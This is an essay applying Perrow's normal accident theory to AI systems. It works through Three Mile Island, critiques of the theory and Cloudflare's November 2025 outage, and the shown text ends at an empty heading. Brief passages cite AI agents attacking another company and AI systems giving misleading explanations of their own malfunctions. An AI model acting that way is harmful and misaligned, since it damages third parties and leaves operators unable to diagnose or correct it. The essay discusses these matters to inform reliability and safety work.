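# Complexity, coupling and unclear signals: why failures in AI systems are hard to diagnose

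## Complexity, coupling and the signals operators see

A normal accident arises from the unforeseen interaction of several failures in a complex, tightly coupled system. The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term in 1984, after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Researchers still dispute his claim that some systems make such accidents inevitable. According to his theory, the operators of these systems often cannot work out what is going wrong in time to act.

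Those people are the system's operators, meaning any person or team that runs a system and can intervene in it, such as a control room crew or the engineer on call at a software company. Operators rarely see a fault itself and have to infer it from gauges, alarms, graphs and complaints. A fault in one part may show up in another part, or hours later, or as a symptom that several causes could produce. One fault can also hide the symptoms of another, which is called masking, and a repair or experiment running at the same time can hide them too. Engineers who run AI systems face all of these problems, and the models themselves make diagnosis harder.

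### Perrow's two axes

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can see. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the result as sequences of events that are "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". Perrow called systems without this property linear. Tight coupling is the absence of slack (spare time, capacity or separation) between parts, so that a change or fault in one reaches the others before operators can stop or contain it.

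Perrow, in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, placed some two dozen kinds of system on a chart with these two properties as its axes. A few of his examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, welfare agencies |

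On an assembly line, a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one place can show up as a wrong temperature somewhere else. A dam is tightly coupled, so when one part fails, others fail too, but people have little trouble understanding what broke. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but they survive because a substitute can take the class and the dean can withdraw a bad decision the next week.

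A system's place on the chart can change. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, restricted what passes between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

Placing a system on the chart also takes judgement. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, repeats the common complaint that the theory lacks criteria for measuring complexity or coupling, and tries to supply some for complexity. He had 32 people operate a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting control system on a PC, half of them in one order and half in the other, and rate each version on a questionnaire. They rated the more complex version as less predictable, observable and usable. The tasks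 were ordinary uses of the lights, so the experiment measured how the system appeared to its users but did not test how much complexity would hinder them in finding a fault.

### Too many explanations and too little time

Complexity makes failures harder to diagnose because it multiplies the possible explanations. Ten components that can each be on or off form 45 pairs that might interact (10 × 9 / 2) and have 1,024 possible configurations (2 to the power of 10). Twenty components form 190 pairs and have 1,048,576 configurations. An engineer who tried one configuration a minute would need about 17 hours to test every configuration of ten components and about two years for twenty.

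The number of possible configurations can overstate how hard a system is to diagnose. Ten components that each either work or fail have 1,024 configurations, but an engineer who can read each component's state directly needs only ten readings to find the right one. If the components are stations in a linear chain and only one is broken, four checks are enough: the engineer checks whether the product is already defective at the middle, rules out half the chain, and repeats. Diagnosis becomes harder when the engineer cannot observe the components directly, or when a component works alone but fails in combination with others. The engineer then has to consider the 45 possible pairs, followed by groups of three and four.

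Sometimes a system fails even though no component is broken. Dulac and colleagues note that working parts can interact in unsafe ways, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026; AUC is a common accuracy score for classifiers) applies this point to AI, where people routinely treat checking each component against its specification as checking the whole system. When a failure comes from such an interaction, operators can test every part, find that each one passes, and still not know what went wrong.

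Tight coupling leaves operators too little time to test the explanations. Suppose that testing one explanation means restarting a component and watching it for ten minutes, but the fault spreads through the rest of the system in five. The operators must act before any test finishes, using whichever explanation looked best at the start. If they act wrongly, the effects spread as fast as the original fault.

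Software teams have two standard ways of building slack back in. A canary release applies a change to a small share of traffic first, to see whether anything breaks. A rollback returns the system to an earlier version known to work, which can end a fault nobody has explained yet, provided the fault came in with the change.

### Indirect signals and ambiguous signals

Perrow listed "indirect information" among the traits of complex systems, along with feedback loops and interconnected subsystems, so poor signals are part of what he meant by complexity. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy write in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023) that in a highly complex system the feedback to operators "may be indirect or ambiguous". Indirect feedback and ambiguous feedback are separate defects, and they mislead operators in different ways.

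An indirect signal measures something related to the state the operator wants to know, so the operator must infer that state. An ambiguous signal is about as likely under one cause as under another. A signal can have either defect without the other. The temperature of an outlet pipe is an indirect sign of the temperature inside a tank, but it works very well if the two always move together. The share of customers receiving errors directly measures something the operator cares about, but it may still be consistent with a dozen causes.

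Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difference easy to see. For two rival causes A and B and a piece of evidence E, its odds form is:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The left side is the odds of A against B after the evidence. The right side contains the prior odds, which are the odds before the evidence, and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under A than under B.

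Suppose a service has become unreliable, and the engineer on call suspects either a bad software update or a failing disk. From experience, the engineer puts the odds at 4:1 in favor of the update, then notices that responses are slow. A bad update would cause slow responses 60% of the time and a failing disk 50% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the odds rise to 4.8:1. If these are the only two possible causes, the probability of a bad update rises from 80% to 83%. Now suppose the engineer had instead tested the disk, using a test that always passes a healthy disk and wrongly passes one failing disk in fifty. If the disk passes, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the odds rise from 4:1 to 200:1.

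It would take 22 independent symptoms, each with a ratio of 1.2, to outweigh that one test, and symptoms are rarely independent. Ten alarms that all depend on the same slow database provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose the engineer never runs the disk test and relies on an indirect signal, a dashboard entry that reads "disk healthy" but means only that the disk answered its last query. Failing disks answer most queries, perhaps 80% of them, so the true likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, and the odds should move to 5 to 1. An engineer who mistakes the dashboard entry for a real test of the disk will multiply by 50, arrive at 200 to 1, and stop considering the disk. An ambiguous signal, read correctly, leaves operators about as uncertain as they were before, but an indirect signal mistaken for a direct one can make them nearly certain without good reason.

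The formula compares only causes that someone has thought of, which is a serious limitation in complex systems. The odds can favor the update over the disk by 200 to 1 even when neither caused the failure and the real cause is an interaction between two other components that nobody has considered.

Operators do not multiply ratios during an emergency. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course text on Perrow's book, summarizes his account of what they do instead. They make a tentative choice based on ambiguous information, and in doing so they form a mental model of the situation. If the first few results fit the model, they forget that the choice was tentative. Later results that contradict the model then seem mysterious, when they should be treated as evidence that the first choice was wrong. In terms of odds, the early agreement was often weak evidence, because the rival explanation predicted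 the same results.

### What AI models add

A modern AI model's behaviour depends on numerical parameters adjusted during training, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the model will do with a new input. Bianchi and colleagues class AI systems as highly complex largely for this reason, and give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters. This stretches Perrow's idea somewhat, because his complexity concerns how parts affect one another, and a very large model working alone, with a person reading its output, has few other parts to affect. But the effect is similar for someone trying to diagnose a fault, since they have to infer the state of a component that nobody can inspect.

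Their better example is machine translation. In early systems, one program labelled the parts of speech, another replaced the words with their translations, and a third put the right endings on them. Each stage needed its own sanity checks, which flagged problems and kept errors from reaching later stages. Today a single neural network does the whole job, so an engineer facing a bad translation has little to examine besides the input and output. The halving trick that finds the broken station on an assembly line does not work here because there are no intermediate stages to check.

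Bianchi and colleagues also add to Perrow's scheme a property they call incompleteness, meaning that AI systems usually work only up to a certain level of performance. They raise it as a safety concern, but it also makes diagnosis harder. If a model gets some answers wrong even when healthy, a wrong answer is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose a model errs on 5% of requests when healthy and on 6% after some fault. One error then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the same as the slow responses above. The team would need roughly 4,000 answers to tell the two error rates apart with conventional statistical confidence, and someone would have to grade them all. Developers often rely instead on an evaluation, a fixed set of test tasks on which they score a model's answers. An evaluation is easy to repeat, but it only indirectly measures how the model performs on users' actual requests.

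Randomness also makes failures harder to diagnose. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. With ordinary software, engineers first try to reproduce the fault, which is harder with a model. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, five reruns will all come out clean 59% of the time, and it takes 29 reruns to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%.

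A conventional program that receives data it cannot handle often stops and prints an error message, sometimes with the number of the line where it failed. A language model that receives a garbled document, or the wrong one, will usually return a well-written answer anyway, and the monitoring software records a successful request. Nobody learns of the problem until a reader notices that the answer is wrong, and even then the reader may well assume that the question caused the error.

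A conference paper by Donald Norman in NASA's archive attributes the difficulties human controllers have with automation in abnormal situations to inadequate feedback from the equipment. Language models, by contrast, give operators plenty of feedback, including explanations of the models' mistakes, but operators cannot easily tell which of it is true.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions a household robot with an added module that explained its failures in plain language, for instance that it could not reach an object because the object was too far away. The explanations were right about 90% of the time and helped inexperienced users correct the fault. But the paper warns that an AI that gives misleading information about a malfunction is harder to fix than one that reports only that it has malfunctioned. Williams and Yampolskiy would accept this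 risk if the explanations are accurate enough, if there is a bound on how wrong they can be, or if the operator knows to second-guess them.

Williams and Yampolskiy read Perrow as saying that a normal accident differs from a component failure because operators cannot comprehend the events that lead to it. They argue that as AI components grow more complex and take on broader roles, they make systems harder to comprehend, so normal accidents should become more common. The argument is plausible but theoretical, since they do not compare accident rates in systems with and without AI components.

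Their more practical contribution is a list of factors that decide whether a person can step in before a malfunction becomes an accident. The factors are how long an AI output takes to have its effect, how observable the system's state is, how often and how closely people look at it, and whether they can correct a problem once they find it. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner acts within seconds, and its owner can seldom tell where it will go next and hardly ever watches it, but none of this matters much because the owner can reset it. Automated stock trading, by contrast, can go from apparent normality to catastrophe before anyone realises that something is wrong. More automation also tends to weaken both monitoring and correction, because operators pay less attention to a system that runs itself and gradually lose the skill to take over from it.

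### Tool use and tighter coupling

In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI models were "not tightly coupled" because few systems connected models to one another, but the same essay also calls AI systems "increasingly coupled" and points out that many language applications were already chains of models. In one of their examples, children ordered toys through Amazon's Alexa without their parents' knowledge, which they could do because the speech recogniser was connected to a credit card. Bianchi and colleagues expected coupling to tighten. For a self-driving car that takes instructions through a language model, they suggested a confirmation screen, so that a person would have to approve an action before the car carried it out.

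Coupling has tightened since then, mostly through agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or calling other services. A chatbot's reader provides slack, because a bad answer has no further effect until the reader acts on it. An agent may edit files or send emails without anyone checking its output first.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, measured part of this change. He collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software, and separated those that only read or analyse information from those that change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, downloads don't measure use, Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the tool packages, and he warns that the data may mostly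 show what developers were trying out. The figures are therefore decent evidence of the trend, but weak evidence of how many working systems now run without a person in the loop. That depends on configuration as well as on tools, since the same coding agent can ask for permission at each step or carry out a long series of actions from a single instruction.

Many agents also run on the same few underlying models. Perrow lists "common-mode connections" among the traits of complex systems, meaning that one component serves several others and takes them all down when it fails. A shared model fits this description well. Stein points out that a flaw in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that bad patterns of behaviour spread faster among very similar agents. The operator of any one product sees only that product misbehaving, and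 has little evidence that the cause is a component shared with other operators.

*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025) observes that when agents work together, each one's actions change the situation in which the others decide. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents played repeated coordination games and developed collective biases that no single agent had. Testing those agents one at a time would not have revealed the biases. This is a fairly pure example of Perrow's interactive complexity, though it comes from a laboratory game.

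Engineers have to diagnose failures from the trace, the recorded sequence of messages and actions of an agent or group of agents. Using it to work out which component and which step caused a failure is called failure attribution. Outsiders often don't even have the trace. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that existing incident reporting processes rely largely on public data, which omit information such as an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts.

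AI systems do not all belong in the same corner of Perrow's chart as a nuclear plant. In March 2026 Stein still described the large-scale risks of agents acting in concert as mostly theoretical. By August a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), was applying Perrow's term to a real attack by AI agents on another company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly advises that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment has to describe the interactions in that deployment. A model whose drafts are read by a person before they take effect is fairly close to Perrow's university on the chart. The same model would be much closer to the chemical plant if it had unsupervised write access to systems that other agents were also changing.

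## Three Mile Island: a lamp that showed the command, not the valve

The accident behind Perrow's theory began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water out of the reactor for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators believed the valve was shut and the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates an average dose of about 1 millirem for the roughly two million people nearby, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

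### The valve and its lamp

In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam for the turbine. A connected tank, the pressurizer, holds some of the reactor's water under a cushion of steam, which keeps the pressure steady. The relief valve sits on top of this tank. If it fails to shut, operators can stop the flow by closing a backup, the block valve.

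That night a maintenance crew had been clearing clogged resin from one of the feedwater filters. Water probably leaked into the air lines that control the filters' valves, as it had at least twice before, and 36 seconds after 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine shut down two seconds later. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, raising the pressure, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction, although radioactive decay kept producing about 6% of the earlier heat.

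At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close. The control system cut the power that held it open, but the valve stuck open. A lamp on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The lamp showed only whether the valve's solenoid, the electromagnet that works it, had power. Cutting the power turned the lamp off whether the valve closed or stuck, so the signal had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence that the valve had closed. A position sensor on the valve itself would have shown which had happened. Engineers had added the lamp because the valve had already stuck open once, during startup testing.

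The crew made a similar inference about the emergency feedwater. Three backup pumps started automatically, and at 14 seconds an operator saw that they were running. But a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag hid one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Eight minutes passed before Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, found the valves and opened them.

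The delay did not significantly affect the outcome by itself, but it gave the crew a fault to find and repair while a larger one continued. It also made the larger fault harder to see, because without working steam generators the reactor's water heated up again and expanded, raising the water level in the pressurizer.

### A rising level in a leaking reactor

No instrument showed how much water covered the core. The NRC explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so its designers saw no need for a gauge. The staff inferred the amount of water from the level in the pressurizer, which works as long as the pressurizer is the only place that contains steam. With the relief valve open, steam escaped from the top of the pressurizer and water rose to replace it, so the level went up while the reactor was losing water. Five and a half minutes into the accident, the water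 in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed still more water into the pressurizer.

The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion the pressure becomes hard to control and equipment may be damaged. Two minutes into the accident, two large emergency pumps automatically started adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, the other control room operator, shut one pump down and cut the second to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later told the President's Commission investigating the accident that the rising water level in the pressurizer had led him to think the pumps were adding too much. The crew also began deliberately draining water from the reactor.

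Over the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons through the stuck valve and the drain, or about 320 gallons a minute. The remaining pump was adding less than a third of that amount, though both pumps together could add more than three times as much as was being lost.

A second gauge contradicted the operators' explanation:

| | Pressurizer level | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Too much water | Rises | Rises |
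| A leak, as the training described it | Falls | Falls |
| What the operators saw | Rises | Falls |

The readings matched neither pattern the crew knew. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at 4:45 and later said he had never seen a high level together with a low pressure. The crew acted on the level, but the pressure was the better guide because overfilling would not explain the falling pressure. A leak at the top of the pressurizer explains both readings, but the crew's training had not covered that kind of leak.

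The operators could have checked whether the relief valve was open by closing the block valve, which was quick and reversible. If the relief valve was open, the leak would stop and the pressure would recover, and if it was already shut, nothing would change.

The operators could also have compared the consequences of each possible mistake. Cutting off water to a leaking system could damage the core, which was worse than the equipment damage they risked by adding water to a full one. If they had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have stayed minor even if nobody had found the stuck valve. But their training had made them worry mainly about overfilling.

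### How the first diagnosis survived two hours of evidence

Whatever leaves the relief valve flows through a pipe to a drain tank in the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Under one emergency procedure, a pipe temperature of 200°F indicated that the valve was open. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F, and recorded temperatures reached 285°F.

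Zewe had reasons to disregard the high temperature readings. The relief valve or a neighbouring one had been leaking slightly for some time, so readings from the pipe were often close to 200°F anyway, which masked the new, larger leak. He also expected some leftover heat because the valve had just opened. Later readings would have shown whether the heat was left over or the leak was continuing, because a pipe cools once nothing hot is flowing through it.

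Other signs followed, and the crew dealt with each of them separately:

| Time | Signal | What it measured | What the operators made of it | What would have pointed to the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:11 | Alarm for high water in the containment sump | Water collecting at the bottom of the building | Water of unknown origin; they stopped the sump pumps to avoid spreading it | The state of the drain tank, where a safety disc burst at 4:15 |
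| About 4:20 | Rising temperature and pressure in the building | Heat and steam escaping from the drain tank | A need for cooling; they turned on coolers and fans | The same tank |
| 4:20 | High neutron count | Neutrons from the core, more of which got through as steam displaced water | They did not recognise it as a sign of steam | The water's temperature, compared with its boiling point at that pressure |
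| Soon after 5:00 | Violent shaking of the main coolant pumps | Pumps moving steam as well as water | A threat to the pumps and pipes; they had shut off all four by 5:41 | The same comparison |

Each response made some sense alone. But suppose each of these four signals and the hot pipe had a one in three chance of an innocent explanation. If those explanations were unrelated, all five would be innocent only one time in 243, whereas a single open valve would explain them all. The crew never combined the evidence this way. They fit Perrow's description of operators who forget that their first choice was tentative.

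The evidence is much easier to add up afterwards, when someone has picked out the five signals that mattered. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Faust told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because it was giving them no useful information. The computer's printed record of the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind, so the crew could not use it to work out the order of events.

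The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, and accounts differ on why. During a conference call shortly after 6:00, Leland Rogers of Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had asked whether the valve was shut. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

The pressure began to rise, as it should when a leak stops. But the operators had not worked out how much water they had lost, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core stood above the water. They did not turn the emergency pumps back up until almost an hour after they stopped the leak, and then ran them for only 18 minutes.

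### Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable

The Commission asked Perrow to take part in its investigation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents, and investigators at the time routinely blamed faulty machines or the people running them. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) listed the industry's changes after the accident, including those to training, equipment and design, and called them "useful, if minor". He thought the problem was the kind of system a nuclear plant is.

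*Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a short commentary on his 1984 book, quotes him as calling an accident normal if complexity and coupling "inevitably will produce" it. By "normal" he meant inherent in the system, however rare. The commentary objects that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, which cannot cause an accident unless some event sets it off. Perrow can easily answer that valves stick and pumps stop in every plant sooner or later.

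A more serious difficulty is that almost any accident is inevitable if people wait long enough. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A fleet of 400 reactors accumulates 10,000 reactor-years in 25 years, and the chance of at least one accident in that time is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

After a century, the cumulative chance of an accident is 98%. The same arithmetic applies to dams and bicycles, so for his thesis to be informative about nuclear plants in particular, Perrow needs to explain why people cannot keep lowering the yearly chance.

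One of his two reasons is that safety devices add parts, and so add interactions that nobody has foreseen. Three Mile Island supports this. The misleading lamp was added in response to an earlier failure of the valve. The emergency feedwater valves may have been left closed after a safety test of the emergency pumps two days before, although investigators never established why they were closed.

Perrow's other reason was that he thought no organisation could fully meet the demands of both complexity and tight coupling. According to *Book Review*, complexity requires operators who can act promptly and independently, because nobody can write instructions for interactions that nobody predicted, while tight coupling requires central control, because one operator's actions quickly affect everyone else.

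The accident fits his account of coupling less well. The first seconds went too fast for anyone to intervene, but the operators then had well over an hour in which closing one valve or turning up the pumps would have saved the core. They had time to act but did not know what to do. Better instruments might therefore have been enough, even with the plant's parts as tightly coupled as they were.

### The high-reliability reply

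Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that had run hazardous operations for long periods with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations and concluded that the right habits can prevent the accidents Perrow thought inevitable. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), criticise both views but usefully list those habits. Members of these organisations are preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify their interpretations, attentive to day-to-day operations and committed to recovering from trouble, and they defer to experience. In a crisis, the front-line workers who know the equipment best take over decisions.

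These habits would have helped at Three Mile Island. An organisation preoccupied with failure would not have let the filter leak recur, or tolerated a relief valve that kept its drain pipe near 200°F. A crew reluctant to simplify might have asked why the pressure was falling.

Redundancy is harder to defend, because backups can fail together. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops landing planes. If each of them independently misses an error 10% of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand times. But if they share a mistaken belief, all three may miss it every time they rely on that belief. Four men handled the early stages of the accident at Three Mile Island, but they had been through much the same training, and all feared an overfilled system. Leveson and colleagues make the same point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, where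 the failure of one rubber seal led to the failure of its backup. Managers had approved the launch partly because they trusted the backup.

Moving decisions to the front line also has limits. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can call off a landing, but Leveson and colleagues point out that this authority covers only calling landings off, which is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come too close to another plane taking off. The operators at Three Mile Island faced a choice more like the pilot's, because adding water protected against one hazard and increased another. They had enough authority but lacked the information to choose well.

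The way the high-reliability researchers chose their cases is also a problem. They found habits shared by organisations with good records but didn't check how often organisations with bad records had them too. The organisations they studied also knew their technology almost completely, changed it slowly, and had few goals that competed with safety. Leveson and colleagues note that the carrier research took place in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences, but most companies are not in that position.

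### Does the accident record support Perrow?

Leveson and colleagues argue that it does not. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet in more than 60 years no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and commercial flying is very safe. They also count oil refineries as manufacturing, which Perrow rated as low-risk, and note that refineries have many accidents. This example is unfair to him, because a refinery surely belongs with the chemical plants on his chart.

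Refineries provide some of the best evidence for his theory. Sammarco describes a study by Wolf, who estimated the complexity of refineries from their processing units, pipes and junctions. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. This is a real test because Wolf measured complexity separately from the accidents. But a refinery with more pipes and junctions also has more places that can leak, so the result does not by itself show that unforeseen interactions caused the accidents.

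Perrow's chart fails the same test. In a footnote quoted by Leveson and colleagues, he admitted that he may have inferred how complex and coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. Someone who judges air traffic control to be loosely coupled because it rarely fails cannot then use its safety as evidence for the theory. Perrow said the remedy was to use more rigorous concepts and to test systems not on his list.

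Perrow attributed the nuclear industry's good record to large reactors not having run long enough to reveal what could go wrong. This was reasonable in 1984. The United States has since gone more than four decades without a worse accident at a commercial reactor, and the NRC credits changes in training, instruments and inspection with significantly improving safety. That fits the view that ordinary measures lower the risk, but no accident-free record can rule out a future accident. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies this as a general weakness of Perrow's theory. It adds that an analyst can often draw a system's boundaries so that an accident does or does not count as normal.

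### Hopkins and the warning from Davis-Besse

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory's concepts are ill-defined and that it applies to only a very small category of accidents. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he denied that it explains even Three Mile Island, its best-known example. He attributed that accident to ordinary management failures, especially failures to pass on information.

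The strongest evidence for this is an event 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% power and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so no serious harm followed. The company and the NRC both investigated, and a company engineer warned in an internal memo that the same sequence at full power could uncover the core. Neither organisation told operators at other plants how to respond to this sequence.

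The Davis-Besse warning concerned the same kind of valve and the same misread gauge, and an engineer had already worked out the consequences. Perrow's defenders can reply that every large organisation receives more warnings than it can act on, and that the important ones stand out only after an accident, but that argument is weak when the warning was this specific. They can also reply that a memo about Davis-Besse might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but some other combination of faults would have caused one at another plant. That may be true, but it no longer uses Three Mile Island as evidence and relies instead on accidents that have not happened yet.

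Much of the disagreement depends on who should have foreseen the interaction. Leveson and colleagues observe that, by Perrow's definitions, a normal accident differs from an ordinary chain of component failures only in that nobody could anticipate it. The four men in the control room had never seen this combination of readings, in the plant or in training, but engineers at the supplier had. Perrow described the operators' confusion accurately, but Hopkins better explains why they were left confused.

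### Leveson's control-based account

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Perrow that complexity and coupling make systems more dangerous. But she objects that he treats them as properties of whole industries, when engineers choose them for each design. Leveson and colleagues suggest that he generalised from American nuclear power, where one basic design had long prevailed for political reasons. They accept his criticism of redundancy but deny that accidents are therefore inevitable, because designers can also make a system safer by replacing a hazardous material, separating parts that need not interact, or removing unnecessary complexity.

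Leveson and colleagues concede that linear, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably, which gives defenders of Perrow part of a fair answer. Companies under commercial pressure may therefore keep building riskier designs even though they know how to build safer ones. Accidents would then be likely for economic reasons, which is a weaker claim than Perrow's but perhaps a more useful one.

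Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first state the constraints that keep a system safe, for instance that water must always cover the core. They then identify who or what enforces each constraint, from automatic devices and operators up to managers and regulators. Each of these controllers needs a model of the system's state, and feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents occur when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, often because a controller's model no longer matches the system.

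STAMP covers both the events in the Three Mile Island control room and the earlier Davis-Besse warning. In the operators' model of the plant, the relief valve was shut and the reactor was full of water, and the feedback from the lamp and the pressurizer gauge didn't correct that model. At a higher level, the supplier and the regulator had learned that operators could misread a stuck valve, but there was no channel for passing this on to the people who needed it. An analyst using STAMP before the accident would have asked how the crew could know that water covered the core, and would have found that no instrument measured this.

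Leveson and colleagues report applying STAMP to real organisations, including NASA's shuttle program after the loss of *Columbia*. In a model of a later NASA program, rushing the schedule caused so much rework that it cut completion time by less than 2%, and it badly harmed safety. These projects show that analysts can use STAMP on large organisations, but a fall in accidents among those that adopt it would be better evidence that it works. A version of the complaint about Perrow's theory also applies to STAMP, because an investigator can find some inadequate control after any accident.

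## Cloudflare, November 2025: an internal fault taken for an attack

On 18 November 2025, many websites that use Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects web traffic, showed visitors error pages for about three hours. About 20% of the web relies on the company, according to Ars Technica's *Widespread Cloudflare outage blamed on mysterious traffic spike*. Its engineers at first suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which an attacker uses thousands of hijacked machines to flood a target with requests. The cause was a faulty file that Cloudflare's own systems kept producing for a machine-learning model.

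Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, Cloudflare's engineers knew within minutes that they had a serious failure, but they struggled to find its source. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, published within a day, chief executive Matthew Prince (2025) described the failure in detail, including the team's mistakes in diagnosing it.

### From a permission change to a crash

The model, part of a product called Bot Management, scores every request on how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to decide whom to block. The model uses features, which are individual traits of a request, listed in a configuration file. Every five minutes, a query on a cluster of database machines built a new version of this feature file, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network.

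The failure developed in five steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change to the cluster's permissions. The cluster stores its data in a database called r0, and users reach the data through a second database called default. Until then, a user who asked for a list of columns saw only those in default. The change made the columns in r0 visible too, as part of work to stop one user's bad query from affecting others.
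2. The query behind the feature file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying a database. On an updated machine it now returned the r0 columns as well, which were duplicates.
3. The duplicate rows became duplicate features, and the file more than doubled in size.
4. The software that routes traffic, called the core proxy, reserved memory for at most 200 features. It normally used about 60, but the new file had more than 200.
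5. The newer version of the proxy checked the limit but had no code for dealing with a file that exceeded it. It called a function named unwrap, which assumes that an operation succeeded and crashes the program's thread if it did not. Requests that depended on the bot module then got an HTTP 500-class error, the standard sign of a failure on the server.

Prince does not explain a small discrepancy in his figures. Doubling 60 features would give 120, well under the limit, so the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed it.

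The database listed its columns accurately, the limit caught an oversized file, and the machine-learning model had no fault. The two mistakes were the missing database name in the query and the missing error handling. Neither had caused an outage like this until the permission change made them interact.

The tight coupling was in how the file spread. Attackers change tactics quickly, so Prince considers it critical to release new versions often and fast. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, contrasts this with how the company releases software. New software gets a canary release, first to employees and then to customers on free plans, and is rolled back automatically if anything looks wrong. Configuration changes had neither safeguard and reached most of the network within seconds.

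Cloudflare did not spend days on each rollout because it needed to move quickly, but it could still have loaded each new file on one server first. That would have exposed the crash almost immediately. Martin Greenfield, who runs a monitoring company, says in Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* that nothing validated the automated configuration before it went live.

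The engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, a precaution that normally limits the damage. But they were updating the database cluster part by part, and any part could produce a file for the entire network. The gradual rollout therefore did little to limit how many customers a bad file reached. It also caused the failure to come and go, which made it much harder to diagnose.

### What the engineers saw

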